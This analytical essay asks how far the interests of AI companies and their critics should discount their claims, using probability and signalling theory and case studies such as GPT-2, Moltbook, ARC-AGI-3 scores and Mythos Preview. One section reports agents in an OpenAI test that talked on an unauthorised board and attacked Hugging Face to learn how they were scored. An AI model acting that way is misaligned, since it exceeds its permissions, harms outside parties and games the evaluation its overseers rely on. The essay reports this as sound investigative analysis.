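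Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, goes further than Walton and denies that this kind of attack is a fallacy. He says real people hardly ever argue that a claim is false because the speaker is biased. He asked Howard Barker, a Canadian climate scientist, about a slide saying that people with much to lose backed almost all critics of global climate predictions. Barker first told the audience he meant that the critics were not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock later suggested to him that such remarks are usually a warning to examine the argument carefully, and Barker replied, "Exactly!" This is weak evidence, because Hitchcock suggested the charitable interpretation himself. People do treat a speaker's motive as a reason to call a claim about AI false. President Trump did this when he called the danger from AI a "HOAX" designed to help China.

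Someone who only means to warn people may also do more damage than he intends. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. In *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, John Woods accepts such attacks as long as the doubt they raise is "presumptive and provisional", so that the accused can remove it by answering.

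### How much an interest takes away

The American philosopher John Pollock distinguished between evidence that undercuts your reason for a conclusion and evidence that rebuts the conclusion itself. Suppose a wall looks red to you, and then you learn that red lamps are shining on it. This undercuts your reason for thinking the wall is red, but gives you no reason to think it isn't, since a red wall would look red under those lamps too. If the man who painted the wall tells you he used white paint, his word rebuts your conclusion. A speaker's interest in a claim undercuts your reason for believing it on their word, but doesn't give you a reason to think it false. If an independent laboratory repeated a company's test and found that the model couldn't do what the company claimed, that would rebut the claim.

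Probability can show how much a speaker's interest weakens a claim as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can break into well-defended networks without help. Then a neutral laboratory announces that the model can. The laboratory would announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. In 1,000 such cases, the claim would be true in 300, and the laboratory would announce it in 270 of those. It would also announce it in 140 of the 700 cases where the claim was false. So the claim is true in 270 of the 410 cases in which the listener hears it, and he should now think it about 66% likely.

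A company that gains from a claim might announce it 90% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. If 300 of 1,000 such claims are true, listeners hear 270 true claims and 560 false ones, so about 33% of the claims they hear are true.

The listener multiplies his starting odds, 3 to 7, by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the announcement is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.2, or 4.5, for the laboratory, and 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, for the company. A ratio of exactly 1 would leave him at 30%, so the company's announcement raises his estimate only slightly. The company's interest makes its announcement weaker evidence for the claim, but gives him no reason to go below 30%. He would have a reason to do so only if the ratio were less than 1, meaning that the speaker was more likely to make the claim when it was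 false.

Some speakers may be more likely to make a claim when it is false. A company whose model really could break into networks might keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, while a company whose model couldn't would be free to boast. If a company made the claim 50% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, its announcement should lower a listener's belief in the claim from 30% to about 21%. A critic who thinks AI companies behave like this has to argue for it, because the usual charge of marketing is only that they would make the claim whether or not it was true.

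| Who makes the claim | Chance of making it if true | Chance of making it if false | Listener's belief afterwards (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral laboratory | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| A company that gains from the claim | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| A company that would hide the truth | 50% | 80% | 21% |
| A company that loses by the claim | 50% | 5% | 81% |

Evidence that the speakers are sincere doesn't justify using the first row instead of the second. An engineer who joined a company because she feared AI may honestly read an ambiguous test result as alarming, but she would also have raised the alarm in most of the cases where nothing was wrong, which is all the 80% means.

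Thirteen companies like the one in the second row would together shift the listener's belief slightly more than one neutral laboratory would, if each company judged the matter independently.

All these percentages are invented. To estimate real ones, somebody would have to collect a company's past claims and count how many held up.

### Talk that costs nothing

A listener can sometimes learn from an interested speaker, and economists have worked out how much. In a 1982 paper, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel considered a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and wants a slightly different response from the one the listener would choose. The speaker can say anything without penalty, and the listener can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

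Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the company knows the value. The public wants its caution to match the danger exactly. The company wants the public to respond as though the danger were 10 points higher, perhaps because a frightening model looks valuable. If the public believed the company's exact figures, the company would add 10 to each. The public would learn to subtract 10, the company would add more, and the figures would soon be uninformative.

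In Crawford and Sobel's theory, the company can still send a rough message, saying "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The public responds to "low" as it would to a danger of 15 and to "high" as it would to 65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, the company would like a response of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. Below 30 it does better by honestly saying "low", and above 30 by honestly saying "high". But if the company wanted a response 25 points higher than the public did, it would have a reason to say "high" whatever the truth was, and the public would do best to ignore it.

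On this theory, people can learn something true from an interested speaker as long as his goals aren't too different from theirs, but they should not take his precision seriously. If an executive who gains from alarm puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, his listeners learn little more than that he calls it high. Real companies should be somewhat more trustworthy than the speaker in the theory, because they make many statements over the years and people can sometimes find out later which were true.

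### What makes a cost convincing

Defenders of the AI companies reply that the warnings have hurt the companies, and list the losses. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed why the size of a loss isn't enough to make a claim credible. He considered employers who can't tell which job applicants are able. They can learn something from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, but only if getting the degree is harder for less able people. If it were equally hard for everyone, either all the applicants would get one or none would, so employers couldn't use it to tell them apart. For the same reason, a company's loss is evidence of danger only if the company would have lost more by giving the same warning when there was no danger.

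Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons fails this test, because the company would have suffered just as much if its models had been harmless. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic cares about limits on how the government uses its models, but it is almost no evidence of what the models can do.

Holding back a finished model, as OpenAI did in September 2026, is more convincing than a warning alone. Delaying a dangerous model costs a company less than delaying a harmless one, because sales of the dangerous model would have come with lawsuits and perhaps a ban. Outsiders still have to rule out other explanations. The model might have been too expensive to run or not good enough to sell, and the company would look better if it cited caution instead.

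American federal courts have a rule for statements that hurt the speaker. They generally refuse to hear evidence of what someone said outside the courtroom, but they make an exception if the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to his finances, or so likely to get him sued or prosecuted, that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. In criminal trials, they may also ask for other evidence that the statement is trustworthy. Courts apply the rule to each statement separately and consider how it could have harmed the speaker when he made it.

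Critics and defenders would do well to ask whether each claim could hurt the speaker. "Our agents broke into another company's servers" is an admission against interest, because it gives that company grounds to sue. "AI may one day end humanity" gives nobody grounds to sue today, so it carries much less risk for the speaker. The same executive may say both in one interview. An admission is also weaker evidence when the speaker expects the facts to come out anyway, as a company may if the victim has already called in investigators.

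A listener who can't decide whether a warning hurts the company can give equal weight to the critics, who would put the company in the second row of the table, and the defenders, who would put it in the fourth. He would then expect the company to give the warning 70% of the time if the claim were true and 42.5% of the time if it were false, so hearing it should raise his belief in the claim from 30% to about 41%.

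But the warning should also affect his view of the dispute about cost. The company would issue a warning in 830 of 1,000 cases if the critics are right, but in only 185 if the defenders are. The warning therefore makes it more likely that the critics are right and that warning cost the company little. Companies that warn constantly can expect less credit for each warning, unless they can show what the warnings cost them.

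### People who profit from calm

Lewis also complained that the Bulverist exempts his own beliefs. A reader's comment on *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (A Pilgrim in Narnia, 2017) quotes his remark that the method is to show that the other man's beliefs have causes while our own have reasons. People who attribute every warning about AI to share prices should examine reassurances about AI in the same way.

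Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who called the AI companies' fears a "distraction", would lose sales if governments slowed the training of new models. He would probably say much the same whether or not the fears were justified. Suppose he would reassure the public 95% of the time if there were no danger and 85% of the time if there were. A listener who thought there was a 30% chance of danger should lower that estimate to 28% after hearing him. An announcement from Huang that the danger was real would be much more informative, because it would go against his financial interest.

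Rival laboratories have interests too. Alexander, who rejects self-interest as an explanation for Amodei's warnings, mentions in brackets that the unworried Yann LeCun has an AI company. LeCun is betting on a different kind of AI, so he gains if investors think that language models are overrated. His interest is relevant to Alexander's point, because Alexander is counting independent experts and LeCun isn't one. But LeCun has published his reasons for thinking that language models will fall short, and his company's value has no bearing on whether those reasons are good.

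Sceptics of AI have things to sell too. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, September 2026) recommends reading for people upset by the latest warnings, and the first item is Bender and Hanna's own book. *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*, by the blogger profbachman, lists other books and newsletters built on opposing hype, including *AI Snake Oil* by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Cory Doctorow had a new book to promote, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, when Salon interviewed him for *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026). The interviewer cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 16% of Americans expected AI to be good for society and 40% expected it to be bad, so books against AI have a large audience. People who fear AI also sell books, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a bestseller in 2025 with *If Anyone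 Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Books critical of AI earn their authors very little compared with the value of an AI company founder's shares, but even a small interest can keep someone from changing their mind. It would be awkward for a critic who published a book called *The AI Con* to announce a year later that the product works, as it would be for a founder to tell investors that it doesn't.

Even so, the same test counts more heavily against the companies than the sceptics, because the companies ask for trust more often. Readers who doubt Bender's published argument about form and meaning can check each step themselves, whatever her interest in selling books. But the companies have so far controlled who can test their unreleased models.

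Sceptics sometimes ask readers to trust one group of sources over another. An opinion article in Scientific American dismisses the companies' "pseudoscientific research reports" and urges the public and regulators to look instead to scholars and activists who practise peer review. This is a sensible rule for choosing whom to believe, since a reviewer normally has no stake in the product, but it gives no reason to think that a particular company report is wrong. Peer reviewers also rarely repeat an experiment, so a reviewed paper can be mistaken for the same reasons as a company's.

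Lee Vinsel applied the test to his own profession when he wrote about the grants available for worrying about new technology, and it applies to him too. The year before his essay on criti-hype, he and the historian Andrew Russell published *The Innovation Delusion*, a book about how society overrates new inventions. An essay accusing other scholars of overrating them may have helped sell the book. His interest matters for his claim that many scholars became "concern trolls", which rests mostly on his own impression of his field, but not for his argument about Facebook, because anyone can look up the size of the effect.

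The fairest approach is to compare what people claim with what they have shown. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) holds AI researchers as well as companies responsible for hype, which it defines as claims about performance or capability, or descriptions of a system, that have no support from experiments or rigorous theory. This definition doesn't depend on motive. Jingyi Qiu, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, has tried to measure how much the abstracts of machine-learning papers overstate what the papers deliver, according to MIDAS's *Measuring AI Hype*. She first asked a language model to rate the exaggeration, and that failed. Such overstatement is hard to measure, but measuring it doesn't require guessing what the researchers hoped to gain.

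### Hype as a way to gain power

The criticism of hype so far has been that it leads people to believe things without enough evidence. Shreya Chowdhary, Justine Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, think this is the wrong complaint. By hype they mean speculative stories, promoted by the industry, in which AI is transformative, inevitable and urgently needed. They object that these stories produce what they call entrenchment, in which power and money collect in the AI industry, its products spread quickly into other sectors, and the public has no say in where the technology goes.

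They deliberately examine what hype does in politics and the economy and leave aside whether it is accurate. They therefore think teaching people how AI works is the wrong remedy, and instead recommend contesting the industry by undermining the legitimacy of those who spread the hype and building organised groups with enough power to pursue other plans for AI.

Hagen Blix argues in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* that calling something hype is a technical claim, whereas the real problem is the political projects that AI serves. He compares this criticism to pointing out that fascists praise free speech while banning books, which doesn't trouble them because they were never trying to be consistent. A scholar in Tech Policy Press' *how to study the phenomenon of tech hype* says that people differ greatly in their power to create hype, because few have the necessary standing or access to platforms.

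Green and his co-authors are right that an accurate claim can do harm. If software really could do half the work in an insurance office, the announcement would help its maker raise money and would frighten the staff into accepting lower pay. It would probably frighten them more than an exaggeration, because they couldn't dismiss it as false. People can also resist AI without first settling what it can do, as striking Hollywood screenwriters did in 2023 when they won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use it.

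None of this is evidence about AI's abilities, and Green and his co-authors don't claim it is. They set aside whether claims are accurate, so when they call a claim hype, they aren't saying it's false. Readers who take "hype" in its ordinary sense will think they are. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni found the same ambiguity in the industry's use of "agent".

"Legitimacy" can mislead in a similar way. It may mean the right to decide what happens or the standing to be believed, and a company can have one without the other. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes checked the global warming forecasts that Exxon's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003, and found that most were accurate. Exxon's critics didn't think an oil company should decide climate policy, but they drew on what its scientists had known.

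If campaigners persuade the public to disregard everything AI companies say, people will also disregard a company's admission that its software broke into somebody's servers. Campaigners most need people to believe statements of that kind. They would do better to attack the companies' right to decide and to examine the companies' reports one at a time.

Organised groups also need to know what the technology can do before they can use their power well. Suppose a hospital asks its nurses' union to accept software that monitors patients overnight. If the software works, the union may want to bargain over how many nurses stay on the ward. If it misses emergencies, the union should insist that nurses can overrule it and that the hospital is accountable for the patients the software fails. Damaging the manufacturer's reputation would strengthen the union's bargaining position in both cases, but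 the union would still need the software's record on real patients to know whether it works.

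## What happened after earlier warnings and earlier accusations of hype?

Nobody seems to have counted how many claims about AI have held up, but we know how a few famous ones turned out, because somebody other than the claimant tested the system, examined the records or waited to see what happened. Some are warnings and boasts by AI companies, and others are forecasts by people who accused the industry of hype.

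### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fluent English for several paragraphs. The company published a small version and kept back the full one because it feared people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI was more cautious in its announcement, calling the decision an experiment that might prove wrong.

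OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already trained a very similar copy and posted it online in August. They put the cost at about $50,000. Parmy Olson wrote in The Straits Times that OpenAI eventually distributed the software and "nothing happened", except that people became more curious about what it was building.

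OpenAI certainly gained attention, and it may have gained investment too. A month after the announcement it set up a for-profit arm, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion. Nobody has shown that the fuss over GPT-2 influenced Microsoft, which also gained OpenAI as a cloud customer, but the warning evidently didn't deter the investment.

OpenAI released the model in stages, which might have prevented the trouble it predicted, but holding back the last version can't have protected people from much. The copy from Brown was online for more than two months before the original and caused no known harm. Researchers at Cornell University also found that readers thought the full model's articles only slightly more credible than those of the version OpenAI had released in August, 6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale.

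The critics who mocked OpenAI in 2019 were right about GPT-2, but the company's warning was more accurate as a forecast about language models in general. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had counted more than a thousand unreliable sites filled mostly with machine-written articles. Anyone who had concluded that machine-written fake news would never become a significant problem was wrong within a few years.

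### Moltbook

In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post and people could watch. Within days the site displayed a count of 1.5 million agents. People shared screenshots of agents founding a religion, complaining about their owners and proposing a private language. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" thing he had seen recently. Schlicht gained a large audience, and in March Meta bought the site.

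Researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. The database showed that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. The site didn't limit how many accounts one person could create, and one of the researchers had used a single agent to register 500,000 accounts. The site had no way to check that a poster was a machine.

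Ning Li of Tsinghua University then tried to find out which posts came from agents acting alone. The software behind most of the agents woke them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone would post at a steady rhythm, and a person giving it instructions would disrupt that rhythm. Li looked at six of the episodes that had made the site famous and couldn't trace any of them to an account whose timing clearly showed an agent acting alone. Three came from accounts whose irregular timing pointed to human intervention, and the evidence for the others was mixed or too thin. The test probably misses some human influence, since an owner can tell an agent in advance to start a religion and then leave it to post on schedule.

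Moltbook is the clearest case of an agency claim that did not hold up. People had attributed to a society of machines content that a much smaller number of human owners had at least partly written or prompted. Karpathy conceded that much of the content was rubbish, but said he was not exaggerating the importance of large networks of agents in principle. By July he had a much better example of their importance.

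### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for that model, claims that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its results table lists 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

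ARC Prize ran Astra itself and published two sets of results on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each set used a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The second harness uses OpenAI's features, which carry over the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features.

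TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness. The correction cuts Astra's lead from 92 percentage points to 55, which is still very large.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for its set-up. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, explains that the standard harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model had to work out the game afresh each time, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's products use those settings, so someone deciding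 whether to buy Astra may learn more from the higher score.

But this also makes the launch table harder to excuse. OpenAI knew that the settings had nearly tripled Sol's score, and still compared Astra using those settings to Sol without them. A footnote disclosed the change for Astra but didn't mention Sol.

The 99.9% is also weaker evidence about Astra than it seems. Astra scored 96.7% using OpenAI's features even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result on the standard harness. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that raised a rival model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level. ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

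OpenAI's launch page also changed after publication. According to TNW, the Fortune journalist Emily Forlini compared archived copies and found five altered results. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The mathematics score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most tests vary by a few points, which doesn't explain a drop of nearly ten points in a competitor's score. But some of the changes favoured Anthropic, and Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the hours before a launch. He proposed that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a figure, which would take them very little effort.

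### The enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had recently set up a biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the laboratory's first result. Anthropic said that its model, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found a system with features similar to those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

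Anthropic's biologists had told Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and picked out 20 candidates. One candidate came from viruses that infect bacteria, and an agent flagged a repeating DNA pattern beside its gene. People then ran the laboratory experiments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Amodei described the finding to the UN Security Council as "preliminary", but said it might be a new way to edit genes.

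Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement, before the results had been confirmed. Nobody knows what the CRISPR-like system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said that they "don't demonstrate gene editing". The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", in remarks that Anthropic released. The company had posted its results online, but no journal had reviewed them.

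A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his own unpublished research, in which he had used Claude extensively, described "essentially the same finding". According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team objects that it had been sharing its work with Claude before Anthropic announced a matching result.

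If Mestre is right, somebody else had found the system first, and Claude may have had help. Dated drafts and laboratory notebooks could prove the first claim, and Mestre also has an interest in the answer, since a scientist's career depends on credit for discoveries. The second claim is harder to check because outsiders can't inspect the training data. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations, and that there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's work.

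Anthropic could make its denial more convincing by repeating the search with a model it had finished training before Mestre uploaded anything. If the older model flagged the same repeats, his notes weren't necessary to find them. That seems quite possible, because the pattern was in the DNA database where anyone could see it, and according to Amodei a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable system.

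The parts of the claim that impressed investors have weakened the most. Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Calling this a discovery is defensible, though biologists chose what to look for and did the experiments. Nobody has shown that the system can edit genes, and Claude may not have been the first to notice it.

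### Mythos Preview

The accusation of marketing held up less well in the case of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic said that this model could find serious flaws in widely used software, and limited access to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for making the most powerful model, and Olson, writing that month, treated the announcement as the latest in a line of frightening advertisements, though she admitted that the warning was difficult to judge "with no insight into the model itself".

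*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the first, the model had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic.

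Ten attempts is a small sample. With three completions, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, if the attempts were independent. The average number of steps is better evidence of an improvement, because it uses all ten attempts. Mythos Preview's advantage depended on the length of the job. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out that on shorter and easier tasks it did about as well as several rival models.

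The practice network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no security staff defending it and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The evaluation also didn't test Anthropic's most alarming claim, that the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. The companies that make those systems are in the best position to confirm that claim, by examining and fixing the flaws.

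Later tests added support for the claim about Mythos Preview's ability, but made that ability seem less unique to Anthropic. AISI reported that a newer version of the model finished the simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the original had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the original Mythos Preview.

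Anthropic may still have been marketing, but this shows that critics couldn't safely treat the announcement as empty. Hospital security staff would have had good reason to see it as a sales pitch, but that would not have justified postponing their software updates.

### Agents that left the test

For years AI companies had warned that agents might act outside their instructions. The warning suited companies that presented themselves as careful and campaigners who wanted stricter laws. In July 2026 it came true at OpenAI, during a test of the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week,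 and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The break-in is hard to explain as an advertisement. Hugging Face had reported it before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI didn't choose when the public would hear about it.

The attack is also hard to explain as another Moltbook. OpenAI's staff had not told the agents to communicate, let alone to attack another company, yet the agents divided up work and gave one another assignments. Rewriting the story without words such as "decided", as described earlier, would leave it almost as alarming. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their tasks, and at least one stayed out after writing that it looked malicious. Critics can still deny that a machine weighed anything up, but agents in the same situation behaved differently, and the text they produced beforehand gave some indication of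 how each would behave.

The agents showed no sign of wanting power or survival, though. Because of a mistake in the test, many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incident confirms the warning that agents can do serious unauthorised things in pursuit of a mundane goal. It is much weaker evidence about whether they might one day try to take control from people.

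The investigation was less independent than its title suggests, as Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues explain. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. The scope left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

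The investigators also say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. The numbers of agents and messages are probably more trustworthy than the overall tone. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, which they describe as often unreliable.

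METR has since called for more thorough inquiries. According to The Decoder, these could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training had caused the misbehaviour and whether the company's remedies would work.

### Vinsel's forecast

In his February 2021 essay on criti-hype, Lee Vinsel also made a forecast, writing that AI was losing momentum, and he called the claims about its effect on employment bunk. He had a small interest in being right because of his book on innovation.

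He had good reasons for the first judgement. Carmakers had repeatedly missed their deadlines for self-driving cars. In the same month, the press reported that IBM was looking for a buyer for its health business, which it had built around Watson, an AI system it had promoted as an aid to cancer doctors.

But he was badly wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT 21 months later. The hacking results alone would have been difficult to imagine in 2021, and AISI writes that the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks only two years before it tested Mythos Preview. OpenAI also says its Astra model helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. The launch page links to the proof, which mathematicians can check line by line, so readers don't need to trust OpenAI about the result.

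Vinsel's error doesn't weaken his argument about critics, since a critic in 2017 who repeated a consultancy's estimate without testing it was careless whatever happened later. But the error does show that scepticism about sellers can't replace an estimate of what the technology will do. Boosters in 2021 were exaggerating what AI could do then, and Vinsel based a prediction about its future on those exaggerations, which were poor evidence for one.

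His second judgement has held up much better. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were describing what machines might be able to do, as McKinsey later did, but many people took the figure as a forecast of unemployment. Thirteen years later American employers have over 20 million more people on their payrolls. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept training them and still complain of a shortage. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

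In August 2026, however, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. AI is a plausible cause because it does best at the written and routine tasks that firms give to beginners. But technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates later hurt some of the same occupations, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

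Employers' own explanations for job cuts are not much help. The Straits Times quotes Sam Altman complaining in 2026 of "AI washing", in which firms blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway. Olson also cites a March briefing from the advisory firm Oxford Economics, which found that hiring rates in the information sector, one of the most exposed to AI, had risen alongside layoffs. It is still fair to call the claim that AI had already caused mass unemployment "bunk", but it would be rash to dismiss the claim that AI is making it harder for some graduates to find a first job.

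### What the sample leaves out

These cases are famous because they were dramatic or embarrassing, so they can't show how often AI companies' claims hold up. An accurate release note about a modest improvement never becomes a scandal, and a false claim about a product nobody bought may never be tested. The earlier probability argument needs a fair count, which would start with a researcher listing every claim a company made in, say, 2024, before knowing how those claims turned out.

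Access may also bias the sample. Anthropic chose to let AISI test an unreleased model, and OpenAI invited METR. ARC Prize published its results on the day Astra went on sale, so OpenAI must have given it the model earlier. If companies mostly allow outside tests when they expect to pass, those tests will confirm most of the claims they check, whether or not the rest are true. The incident at Hugging Face is an exception, because OpenAI invited investigators after something had gone wrong.

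The results also go out of date. Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts, but a newer version of the same model completed 6 when AISI tested it, and GPT-2's critics looked more completely right in 2020 than they do now. Warnings of human extinction can't be tested this way, because nobody would be left to report that they had come true. A year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence against them, since most of the people giving these warnings place the danger in the future.

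| Claim | Who gained if people believed it | Who checked | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 is too risky to release in full (OpenAI, 2019) | OpenAI | Two Brown graduates, who released a copy, and later users | No known serious harm from GPT-2, though later models caused some of the predicted harms |
| Moltbook's 1.5 million agents formed a society of their own (its admirers, 2026) | Moltbook's founder, and later Meta | Wiz and Ning Li | About 17,000 human owners, and no famous episode clearly began with an agent acting alone |
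| Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 (OpenAI, 2026) | OpenAI | ARC Prize | 99.9% with features OpenAI designed, 62.7% on the like-for-like test |
| Claude discovered a new enzyme system (Anthropic, 2026) | Anthropic | Outside biologists, in part | An interesting pattern with an unknown function, which a Copenhagen researcher says he found first |
| Mythos Preview is dangerously good at hacking (Anthropic, 2026) | Anthropic | AISI | Held for weakly defended networks (3 of 10 full attacks), untested on well-defended ones |
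| Agents may act outside their instructions (AI companies and safety researchers) | Companies that sell themselves as careful, and campaigners for regulation | Wijk and colleagues, on OpenAI's terms | Held, with about 700 agents joining an attack on a real company |
| The wind is leaving AI's sails (Vinsel, 2021) | Vinsel, slightly | Anyone who has tested later models | Wrong |
| Claims about AI and employment are bunk (Vinsel, 2021) | Vinsel, slightly | Labour economists | Mostly right about jobs overall, doubtful for young workers in exposed jobs |
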